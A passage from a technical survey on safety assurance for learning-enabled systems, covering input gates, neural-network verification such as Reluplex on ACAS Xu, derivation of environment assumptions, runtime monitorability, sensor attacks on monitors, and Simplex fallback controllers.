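If the car is travelling at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres an hour), the clamp gives the system a false speed, and the car keeps a gap of 15 metres where the network would otherwise have set 45. If the speedometer is broken and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the clamp happens to restore the right value. The gate cannot distinguish these cases because it receives (5, 1) in both. It also misses the error when the car is travelling at 50 metres per second but the speedometer shows 12. The input is then (1.2, 1), which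 lies inside the box, and the car keeps a gap of seven metres.

A gate can therefore enforce the form of an input but can't ensure that it is true. The theorem assumes only that the input has the right form, but the people in the car also need the speedometer to be accurate.

### Signed readings

A manufacturer might try to close this gap by having the speedometer sign its readings. The device uses a secret key to calculate a number from each reading and sends the two together. The gate checks the number with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the reading on the way. An attested sensor also provides proof of which software it is running, typically a fingerprint of that software signed by a chip inside the sensor.

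Signature checks keep out readings that someone has invented or altered on the way, but they don't show whether a reading is accurate. A speedometer that counts wheel turns will show too high a speed if a garage fits smaller wheels, and it will still sign that speed. A camera that signs its images will also sign a picture of a printed photograph held in front of the lens. Signatures don't always prove origin either, because a thief who has the key can sign anything, and an old message keeps its valid signature when someone sends it again. To stop repeats, the message must carry a counter or a time that the gate can check, which is another restriction on form.

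### A true value that did not fit

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows the opposite problem, a value that was true but had the wrong form. The rocket was lost, and an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions reported on the loss the following month. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4 software in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can be at most 32,767.

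The engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion might fail. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent of capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was correct for the velocity value on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The unit's specification did not include the new trajectory, so nothing prompted anyone to recheck the range.

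About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number became too large to convert and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

A gate could have enforced this range with two comparisons. Clamping the value to 32,767 would have made it wrong but done no harm, because the routine served no purpose after lift-off. In the car, clamping a true reading could cause a crash. To choose between clamping and rejecting a value, engineers need to know what the system uses it for as well as its allowed range. The main computer also lacked a recogniser for valid flight data, which might have rejected the diagnostic pattern.

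### Input boxes for a collision-avoidance network

Verifiers can do for larger networks what checking two cases did for the small one. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

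Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated ten properties that such networks should have. Their third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

| Input | Range | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
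| Heading of the intruder, relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians | almost exactly opposite |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 300 metres per second |
| Speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second | about 290 metres per second |

At these speeds the two aircraft would meet within a second unless they were at different heights. The property is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" the best score. The verifier, Reluplex, searches for an input in the box that violates this property. Each of the 300 relu units either passes on its value or returns zero, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases to examine. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating bounds, as in the small example. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about a tenth of the units into cases, the bounds determined which case held for each of the others. Reluplex proved the property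 for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total.

A realistic gate would enforce the full operating range, because the aircraft also needs advice in situations outside this particular box. That range covers a distance of up to 60,760 feet, any angle, an aircraft speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and an intruder speed of up to 1,200 feet per second. Katz and colleagues tested one property over the whole range, whether a network for large vertical separation ever advises a strong turn. Reluplex ran out of time before reaching any verdict on it, which happened with no other property. For another property, the tool found a counterexample, an input on which a network disagreed with the original table.

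Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between thirteen tools that still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, which make 186 tasks across the networks. The contest allows 116 seconds for each task, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, though the tools may not have been able to prove every property they were given for it.

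A test of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gives a better idea of what is feasible. Kaulen ran it on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it left 5 percent undecided. Each question was whether a network would still label a test picture correctly if every colour value could shift slightly. For one type of network on one set of small pictures, the tool proved this for 66 percent when values could shift by 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps, the figure was only 35 percent.

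These results are little help in judging what a gate can enforce, because each box surrounds one known picture. A gate could easily check whether a new frame is within two steps of a stored picture at every pixel, but hardly any frame from a moving camera would pass. A box is far more useful to a gate if it covers everything the system should handle. The contest has one such benchmark, cersyve, where tools must prove safety properties of control systems over their entire permitted range. Those systems have two to six inputs, so a gate needs at most twelve comparisons, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

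The gate must also enforce exactly the box used in the proof. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated ranges to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening a box even slightly can make a true property false, and since 2026 counterexamples have had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a gate checks values in feet but the network receives rescaled numbers, rounding could likewise let through inputs slightly outside the box. The verifier can also make errors. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its tasks contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly claim a property holds.

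### Testing every permitted input

If a gate admits only a small number of different inputs, engineers can run the system on each of them in advance. They then need no theorem and no knowledge of how the system works inside. The system must, however, always give the same output for the same input, which rules out randomness and any memory of earlier inputs. The divider circuit, whose two numbers are 8 bits long, is easy to test in this way. Longer numbers soon put this method out of reach, even at a billion tests per second:

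| Length of each of the two numbers | Possible inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 16 bits | 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |

Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical when behaviour depends on sequences of inputs. A machine that accepts 100 different commands needs only 100 tests if earlier commands don't affect its response. If its behaviour depends on the last ten commands, there are 10²⁰ sequences to test, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion tests per second. Camera images are too numerous to test exhaustively. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, put the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000, which has more than four million digits.

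ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, lies in between. Experts supplied a set of important values for each input, and Păsăreanu and colleagues ran a network on all 2,662,704 combinations. Ten times as many values for each input would have produced 100,000 times as many combinations. The network could also receive inputs between the chosen values, which the tests do not cover. Katz and colleagues make the same objection to earlier tests that used 1.5 million simulated encounters.

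A gate could make the grid test complete by rounding every reading to the nearest grid point, since the network would then receive only inputs that the engineers had tested. Like clamping, rounding would give the network false readings. Nearly every reading would be slightly off, but here the engineers would know how large the error could be. Rounding would also remove one advantage of the networks, which can sometimes outperform the original table because they respond smoothly to values between its entries.

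Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped nearby inputs that should receive the same advice, then used Reluplex to check the whole region around each group, including the space between the points. They found 125 regions where the network always gives the right advice and 52 more where it never gives certain pieces of wrong advice. One region contains every input whose five rescaled values differ from a central point by at most 0.28 in total, so a gate can check whether an input belongs to it by adding up the five differences. For inputs outside all the regions, they propose a guard that triggers a fail-safe action.

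## How can a system's assumptions be derived in a form it can check?

Engineers often choose an input restriction first and then try to prove that the system behaves well under it. They can also start from the system and its guarantee and calculate the weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding condition under which the guarantee still holds.

For the divider circuit, the weakest assumption is that b is not zero. Assuming that b is greater than one would also be enough, but it is stronger than necessary. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give a general definition. If M is the part of the system that engineers can analyse, P is the guarantee and N is anything they might connect to M, then A is the weakest assumption if, for every N,

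M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A

The "if" direction means that A is sufficient, and the "only if" direction means that A is the weakest sufficient assumption, because any N that violates A can also make the combined system violate P.

A system can monitor an assumption only if it can evaluate it from what it measures. For a car that must not hit anything, the weakest assumption might be that no neighbouring driver will steer into its path, but no sensor can measure that in advance. The car can measure how fast its neighbours are moving sideways, so it can assume a limit on that speed instead. This assumption is stronger because it also rules out drivers who drift a little and then correct themselves. Seshia and colleagues would ideally use the weakest assumption, but they also want the system to check it efficiently and explain a failure to a human operator, which may require a stronger one.

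### The problem in formal terms

Seshia (2019) formalizes this idea in *Introspective Environment Modeling*. Engineers examine the system, which they know, to find out what it needs from an environment they don't know. The system has an internal state x_S, receives sensor readings y and sends commands z. The environment has a state x_E, and the engineers may not know which variables it contains.

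The sensor model, Σ, describes which readings the world can produce. If engineers know the possible states of the environment, Σ links each state to the readings it may cause. Otherwise, Σ is the set of sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. It might exclude a sequence in which the car ahead moves 100 metres in a few milliseconds.

The requirement people care about, Φ\*, refers to the environment itself. For a car, it might be that the distance to every object always stays above zero. The car can't evaluate this, because there may be objects it has not detected. Seshia therefore replaces Φ\* with a specification Φ that mentions only x_S, y and z, such as keeping clear of every detected object for the next few seconds. The replacement is legitimate only if every system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ\* in all environments consistent with Σ. The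 task is then to find an assumption Ψ, also about x_S, y and z only, such that

S ⊨ (Ψ ⇒ Φ) in every environment consistent with Σ

An assumption that is always false would solve this, since it makes the implication vacuously true. Seshia therefore asks for the weakest Ψ that meets two practical requirements. First, the time and memory needed to check Ψ should grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not grow at all. Second, Ψ must fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to switch to a safer mode.

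### Five cars in the next lane

In Seshia's example, an autonomous car is driving at 20 metres per second in an empty lane. In the slower lane to its right is a line of five cars, A to E, with A the nearest. Any of them might suddenly pull out. The autonomous car carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, with a range of 300 metres. Its strategy is to drive straight on and to brake if something moves into its path. The assumption follows in a few steps:

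1. The braking distance from this speed is about 24 to 48 metres, depending on the road surface. Seshia assumes 40 metres, and 2 seconds to stop.
2. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2 metres wide. A car in the middle of its lane has half a metre free on each side, so there is a gap of 1 metre between the autonomous car and a neighbour.
3. Car B must cross this gap within 2 seconds to cause a collision, so it is harmless if it moves sideways at less than 0.5 metres per second.
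4. Car A is closer and has less time, so its limit is 1 metre per second.
5. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so the autonomous car can stop whatever they do.

Seshia doesn't state how far ahead A and B are, but the limits fit distances of 20 and 40 metres. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the assumption is

G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5)

where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds, G means "always", and Δ is the few milliseconds until the next sensor reading. The car then evaluates the condition again. This takes two comparisons, once the car has estimated the speeds.

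The 2 seconds are too optimistic, because a car covers 40 metres in that time only if it keeps going at 20 metres per second. If it brakes steadily to a halt over that distance, it averages 10 metres per second and takes 4 seconds. Car B would then have up to 4 seconds to cross the gap, and its limit would fall to 0.25 metres per second.

The example also assumes that the LiDAR detects every car and measures positions and speeds perfectly, that the controller reacts without delay, and that all the cars start in the middle of their lanes. A lorry 2.5 metres wide would leave a gap of only 75 centimetres, and on a slippery road the braking distance might reach as far as C. In any of these cases, the car could crash even if Ψ were true.

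Engineers can allow for some of these problems by strengthening the assumption. If the measured sideways speed may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the monitor must use a limit of 0.4 for B to ensure that the true speed is below 0.5. But this works only if the system has a variable for sideways speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that systems that work with learned representations often have no such variables unless engineers build special perception modules to supply them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if the mapping from physical states to the events it observes is correct.

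The assumption in the example does less well at giving early warning. Suppose car A is almost stationary and stays in its lane until the autonomous car is 10 metres behind it, then swerves. The assumption fails only half a second before the two cars are level.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, measured the effect of late warnings with a simulated delivery robot. They had proved that a model of the robot stops in time if obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A monitor checked this limit during operation, and the robot began to brake if it observed a faster obstacle within a certain radius. With a suitable radius, the robot avoided some obstacles that broke the limit but still hit those that were too fast. When the radius was too small, it collided even with obstacles that kept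 to the limit.

### Learning from a lost game

Seshia derived the driving assumption by hand and describes the reasoning as tedious even for five cars. Programs can derive assumptions when they also build the controller. In reactive synthesis, a program takes a specification in temporal logic and tries to construct a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. It treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses inputs to break the guarantees and the controller chooses outputs to keep them. If no controller can be sure of winning, the specification is unrealizable, and the program can compute a winning strategy for the environment, called a counterstrategy. The counterstrategy shows what kind of environment behaviour a new assumption has to rule out.

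Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a small controller that answers requests. The environment controls two signals, "request" and "clear", and the controller sets "grant" and "valid". The controller must satisfy four guarantees:

- Every request eventually leads to a grant.
- If clear or grant is on, grant is off in the next step.
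- While clear is on, valid is off.
- Grant and valid are on together again and again, without end.

The environment wins by keeping request and clear on forever. Valid must then stay off, so the controller can never meet the last guarantee. The program proposes the assumption that request is off again and again. This excludes the first counterstrategy, but the environment can still win by keeping clear on and varying request. The program keeps adding assumptions in this way until the controller can win or the search reaches a depth limit set by the user. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the same loop.

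The controller can win only if clear is off for two steps in a row, again and again. Grant can be on only if clear was off in the previous step, and valid can be on only if clear is off in the current step. Assuming only that clear is off again and again is not enough, because an environment that switches clear on and off in alternate steps still wins.

No monitor could detect a failure of this assumption, because the two quiet steps may still come however long clear has been on. A system that has to check its assumption needs a stronger one, for example that whenever clear is on, it is off for the next two steps. A monitor can check this by storing the last two steps. However, the stronger assumption excludes an environment that keeps clear on for ten steps and then off for ten, even though the controller could have handled it.

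People also need to be able to read the assumption. According to Alur and colleagues, an earlier method by Chatterjee and colleagues computes an assumption that is as weak as possible, but outputs it as an automaton (a diagram of states and transitions) that users may find hard to understand. Alur and colleagues instead ask the user which variables to consider, then find the weakest assumptions that fit a few simple forms. Their program discards any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, since a contradiction would make every specification realizable. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) derives assumptions from an "unrealizable core", a formula that captures why the specification fails.

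A synthesised controller can also satisfy its specification in an undesirable way, by making an assumption false, because the specification requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions do. For example, a warehouse robot whose specification assumes that other vehicles keep moving could park across the aisle and block them. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) describes this problem and a synthesis method that addresses it.

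### Mining an assumption that fails early

Seshia adapts the game method to his two practical requirements. So that checking takes little computation, he considers only assumptions of the form "if a is true now, b is not true in the next step". To get an early warning, he uses a graph of all the ways in which the environment can win. Each node is a situation, each arrow is a move, and the error nodes are situations where a guarantee fails. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the starting situation to any error, so forbidding those moves prevents all the errors. The program gives each arrow a penalty for raising an alarm there, and looks for the cut with the lowest total penalty among those that lie at least T steps before any error.

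In his example, car A has to follow car B along a road divided into numbered squares, while a third car, C, may get in between and block the view. If A is about to lose sight of B, it should hand control to the human driver in good time. With T set to one step, the program produces an assumption with three parts. If A is in square 4, B in square 6 and C in square 1, then the next step must not bring

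- B to square 8 and C to square 5,
- C to square 3 while B stays in square 6, or
- C to square 5 while B stays in square 6.

After the first of these moves, C could make A lose B one step later. A larger T would give the driver more time, but the alarm would come further ahead of the danger, so more of the alarms would concern moves that might have turned out to be harmless.

This method works only on small problems, because it has to build the whole graph, and only in a world that engineers can sensibly divide into squares. Seshia also calls its sensor model highly simplified. The notation is another obstacle, because when Li and colleagues tried to write the 423 assumptions in their survey as formulas, temporal logic made up only 3.0 percent of the language elements they needed, while arithmetic made up 10.1 percent.

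*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for learning assumptions about systems with continuous signals, in the form of arithmetic conditions involving several inputs. Engineers can choose between soundness, meaning that the guarantee holds under the assumption, and informativeness. If they give up some soundness, the learned assumption is only a candidate and still needs a proof. On an industrial model, the learned assumptions were close enough to those engineers had written by hand to be useful in practice.

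### The parts around a neural network

A large neural network and all the images it might receive are far too big for such a graph, so Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the network out. They study an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

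They divide the system into two parts. M₁ consists of the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, and M₂ of the camera and the network. M₁ is small enough for a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. When they give M₁ perfect estimates, the model checker finds no errors. They then let M₁ receive any estimates at all, however wrong, and calculate the weakest assumption:

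1. They combine M₁ with the safety property, so that every unsafe run ends in an error state.
2. Working backwards from there, they also mark as errors all the states in which M₂ can no longer prevent an unsafe run.
3. If one sequence of estimates could lead to several states and any of them is an error, they count the whole sequence as an error.
4. They place no restriction on sequences that can never occur in M₁.
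5. They delete the error state. The sequences that remain are the ones that keep the aircraft safe.

Proving that M₂ always satisfies this assumption would, by the assume-guarantee rule, prove the whole system safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible because the network is too complex, and the camera and random changes in conditions such as light are too difficult to model mathematically. They propose using the assumption to monitor the network's output instead.

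The first assumption calculated mentions both the aircraft's true position and the estimates. The aircraft may have no way to find out its true position except through the network, so a second, stronger assumption that mentions only the estimates is calculated for the monitor. Removing variables in this way can make an assumption more restrictive but never less so, and for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone would guarantee safety.

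In the coarsest model, the aircraft can be on the left, in the middle or on the right of the taxiway, and can be heading left, straight or right. It starts in the middle, heading straight. If the network wrongly places it on the left, the controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up on the right, heading right. Only a left turn can now keep it on the taxiway, so the monitor aborts if the next estimate would produce any other command. That next estimate can be wrong about the position, as "in the middle, heading right" is, provided it leads to a left turn. An industrial partner uses such conditions to help determine what the network should be required to do.

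The monitor does not need the true position because the modeled aircraft starts from a known place and responds to each command in exactly one way. A real aircraft may slide on ice, in which case the monitor would track the wrong position and the guarantee would not apply.

The assumptions turned out to be small, even when Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance from the centre line more finely:

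| Possible outputs of the network | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and used its error rates in a probabilistic model. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never broke either safety rule, but the probability that the monitor would abort approached 1 as the run got longer. This happened with both versions of the network, although more slowly with the more accurate one.

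The published error rates show why. When the aircraft is in the middle and heading straight, the network gets its position right 96.2 percent of the time but its heading right only 67.5 percent. At these rates, the monitor would abort about 8 percent of runs by the second estimate. The model is coarse and treats successive errors as independent, so the figure for a real aircraft could be quite different. Still, a taxiing system that aborts nearly every long run would be of little use, even if it were safe.

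*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses measured error rates in its analysis. An expert lists the conditions the system may meet, such as bright and dark lighting, and supplies a dataset for each. The analysis then calculates probabilities for a sequence of these conditions. The result still depends on assumptions about the environment, namely that the expert's list is complete and the datasets are representative.

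### Testing the assumed environment

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) offer a way to find false assumptions among those that engineers have written by hand. They describe the environment with a trace expression, a formula for the sequences of events that may occur. They use this formula to generate both the environment model for the model checker and a monitor that compares real events with the formula.

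Their example is a cruise control that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without any assumptions, the model checker must check all 16 combinations. Engineers might reasonably assume that a driver never presses both pedals at once, which removes four. If the software has a fault that makes it crash when both pedals are down, the proof still succeeds because the model checker skips those four combinations. The software then fails the first time a driver presses both pedals. The monitor would report this event as one the proof did not cover.

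In their experiment, they also assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. They wanted to prove that once the car has judged its situation safe, it will always eventually either judge it safe again or be braking. The two assumptions reduced the proof from 4,906 states and almost 31 minutes to 1,677 states and a little over 8 minutes.

They then changed the program so it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. But the proof still succeeded under the two assumptions. When they ran the program in a motorway simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the violation and correctly identified the false assumption, but only at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, with none of the lead time that Seshia asks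 for.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest using the monitor during testing. Whenever it reports a violation, developers revise the environment model, repeat the proof and test again. If it reports none, the tests have not contradicted the model, but drivers on the road may still do something the tests did not cover. The method also does not separate dangerous violations from harmless ones, such as pressing both pedals in a car that may cope well with it.

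## What can a monitor decide, and what must follow an alarm?

At any moment, a monitor has observed only the beginning of a run, but the condition it checks may concern the whole run. The beginning can be enough to decide some conditions, but it is never enough for others, however good the sensors are.

Henzinger and Saraç define monitorability in *Monitorability Under Assumptions?*. A run is an infinite sequence of observations, and a property is the set of runs that count as good. The monitor can report "satisfied" once every possible continuation gives a good run, and "violated" once every possible continuation gives a bad one. A property is monitorable if, after any finite sequence of observations, some finite continuation would allow the monitor to report one of these verdicts.

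Safety properties are always monitorable, because a monitor can detect every violation in finite time. For example, the first zero proves a violation of "the divisor is never zero". Co-safety properties, such as "the drone lands at some point", are also monitorable, because a monitor can detect every success in finite time. Any combination of safety and co-safety properties using "and", "or" and "not" is monitorable too.

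### A request that may still be answered

The property "every request is eventually acknowledged" is not monitorable. Suppose a monitor has observed ten requests and no acknowledgement. The run satisfies the property if an acknowledgement comes next and no further requests follow, but violates it if only requests come from then on. Both outcomes remain possible after any finite sequence of observations, so the monitor can never reach a verdict.

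Henzinger and Saraç then add an assumption: if a second request follows a request without an acknowledgement in between, no acknowledgement will ever come again. An engineer might believe this of a server that either answers promptly or has crashed. The assumption changes what the monitor can conclude:

| Observed so far | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| request | no verdict | no verdict |
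| request, acknowledgement | no verdict | no verdict |
| request, request | no verdict | violated |
| request, request, acknowledgement | no verdict | the assumption was false |

The property is now monitorable, because two requests in a row can follow any beginning that does not already settle whether the property holds. But as with the water tank of Cimatti and colleagues, the verdict "violated" is reliable only if the assumption holds. The verdict would be wrong if the server was merely slow and would have answered both requests a second later.

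Monitorability also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will report every violation. The definition requires only that a verdict always remains possible. Suppose a single request arrives and nothing follows it. The assumption permits this run, and the run violates the property, but the monitor never reports a violation because an acknowledgement could still arrive at any time.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that whenever one signal rises, a second must rise within five time steps. This is a safety property, and a monitor can detect any violation after five steps. But if the second signal rises at the sixth step, that now counts as a violation.

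A stronger assumption can make a monitorable property unmonitorable. For example, suppose a property requires that a fault signal never occurs and that, from some point on, the system sends only "ready". A monitor can report a violation if the fault signal occurs. If engineers assume that it never does, no observation can settle whether the property holds, so the property is no longer monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç also prove that every property is monitorable under some assumption, but that assumption may be useless. For the property that a signal occurs infinitely often, the assumptions their constructions produce are the property itself, its opposite, and one that no run satisfies.

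A second monitor can sometimes check the assumption. Suppose a shop's refunds must never outnumber its deliveries, and its deliveries must never outnumber its orders. Checking both rules takes two counters. A monitor that assumes the second rule holds needs only one counter, and another monitor with one counter can check that assumption.

### Conditions that leave no trace in the readings

The definition of monitorability takes the observations as given. In a real system they are sensor readings. If two situations produce the same readings, the monitor must give the same verdict in both. If the restriction holds in one and fails in the other, the monitor is wrong about one of them.

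*Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies an aircraft landing while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision from a sequence of imperfect sensor readings. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the same scenario and defines an ideal monitor, which calculates the risk as well as the readings allow. Even this monitor's estimate can be wrong, because it relies on the sensors for the vehicles' positions. The paper therefore looks for cautious monitors, whose estimate of the risk is never below the ideal monitor's.

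Definitions of a monitor's errors reflect the same limit. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) counts a missed alarm when the monitor raises none even though the readings imply a risk above a chosen threshold. In one example, a sequence of readings implies a 13/22 probability that the system is in the bad state, so with a threshold of 1/4, a correct monitor raises an alarm. In the other 9 of 22 cases the system is not in the bad state, but the alarm still doesn't count as false under this definition.

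### When an attacker controls some of the readings

Engineers can measure the rate of random sensor errors, but an attacker can choose the worst possible error. Suppose three thermometers measure the same water, and an attacker may control at most one of them. If they show 20, 20 and 90 degrees, the water is at 20 degrees, because at least one of the two matching readings must be correct. If there were only two thermometers and they showed 20 and 90, nobody could tell which was right. In general, engineers need 2q + 1 thermometers to tolerate q corrupt ones.

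In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a general version for a mobile phone network. A learned controller shifts traffic between cells, and a monitor hands control to a simpler program if the load gets too close to a limit. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can easily own. The attacker can set up to q measurement channels to any values and can influence the learned controller.

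The theorem concerns a monitor that intervenes only when the true load has left the region where the learned controller may operate. Such a monitor keeps the network safe against every attack of this size if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. This means that after removing any 2q channels, engineers could still work out the load of every cell from a series of measurements on the remaining channels and a model of how load spreads. The theorem assumes that measurements have no noise, that the monitor reacts without delay, and that the controller can push the network into the states the attacker wants to hide.

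The number is 2q because the attacker can exploit uncertainty about which channels are corrupt. Suppose a safe state and a dangerous state differ on only four channels, and the attacker controls two of them. When the network is in the dangerous state, the attacker can set those two channels to the values they would have in the safe state. Two of the four channels then match the safe state and two match the dangerous state. The monitor cannot determine whether the attacker falsified the first pair to hide a real danger or the second pair to fake one.

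A monitor often doesn't need to know the whole state, which can let it tolerate more corrupt channels. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, the monitor can tolerate one corrupt channel if it needs to know every cell's load, two if it needs only one cell's load, and three if it needs only the total. Trusted measurements help more. The network starts with two counters inside the base stations, where handsets cannot falsify them. Adding a third lets the monitor determine every cell's load from the counters alone, even if all six handset channels are corrupt.

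Without 2q-sparse observability, a monitor that relies on one plausible explanation of the readings can miss the danger. In one simulation, the load left the safe range at step 16 and reached 52.9 times the limit while the monitor's estimate kept falling. A more conservative monitor checks every state that fits the readings and intervenes if any is too close to the limit. It intervened at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58 of the limit. This monitor stays safe even without that condition, but the attacker can force it to intervene by making a dangerous state look possible.

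With noisy readings, it avoids needless interventions if and only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where v is the largest possible noise, τ₀ is the highest load at which the learned controller should be free to run, and τ is the load at which the monitor intervenes. The number γ measures how clearly a change in the relevant load shows in the readings after the removal of the worst 2q channels. Noisier sensors therefore need either better channels or a wider gap between normal operation and the alarm.

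These results come from a simplified linear model, and Al-Eryani makes claims about the mechanisms, not the exact numbers. The attacker also needs a precise model of the network. A 1 percent error in that model made the attack detectable in 92 percent of random trials, and a half-percent error made it detectable in 76 percent.

### A simple controller in reserve

The alarm formula of Sokolsky and colleagues requires only that an alarm sounds when the assumption fails. In a moving car, something must also take control. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, provides a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers verify the safe controller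 and the switching rule, and can leave the high-performance controller unverified. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the safe controller need not offer the same functions as the high-performance one. For example, a delivery drone's safe controller might only be able to land.

The switch must happen early enough. Könighofer and colleagues warn that methods which intervene only when a violation begins may be too late for self-learning systems. The requirement is

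detection time + switching time + recovery time ≤ time before harm

Suppose the water in a boiler heats by at most 2 degrees a second and does damage above 100 degrees. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect a problem, switching to the fallback takes 1 second, and the valve that the fallback opens takes 5 seconds to stop the rise. In those 8 seconds the water could heat by up to 16 degrees, so the monitor's alarm threshold must be 84 degrees or less.

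| Region | Meaning | In the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| safe | no harm has occurred | up to 100 degrees |
| recoverable | the fallback can still prevent harm | up to 90 degrees |
| trigger region | the advanced controller may run | up to 84 degrees |

At 92 degrees the water is still in the safe region, but the valve can no longer keep it there. Al-Eryani says it is a common error to confuse the safe region with the recoverable one. Engineers may also not know exactly how much the fallback can handle, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as a limit on the switching rule. If engineers can prove only that the valve works from 80 degrees, they must set the trigger at 74, and the fallback will take over more often than necessary.

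The backup controller may also have to do more than stop the rise. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires it to keep the system within the safe region while returning it to its normal operating region by a deadline.

Engineers also have to account for every delay. In mobile networks, the faster control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that checking can use only a fraction of this time, because producing a decision and carrying it out also take time. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) measured how long it took to deliver a new setting in a network where a program arbitrates between AI agents. The median was 265 milliseconds over 750 measurements. The paper estimates that the full loop takes about 7 seconds, including the agents' five-second cycle and about a second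 for collecting data. The arbiter waits 8 seconds, and the test equipment will not start a run if the waiting time is set below the estimate. Delivering the settings a different way would require new measurements.

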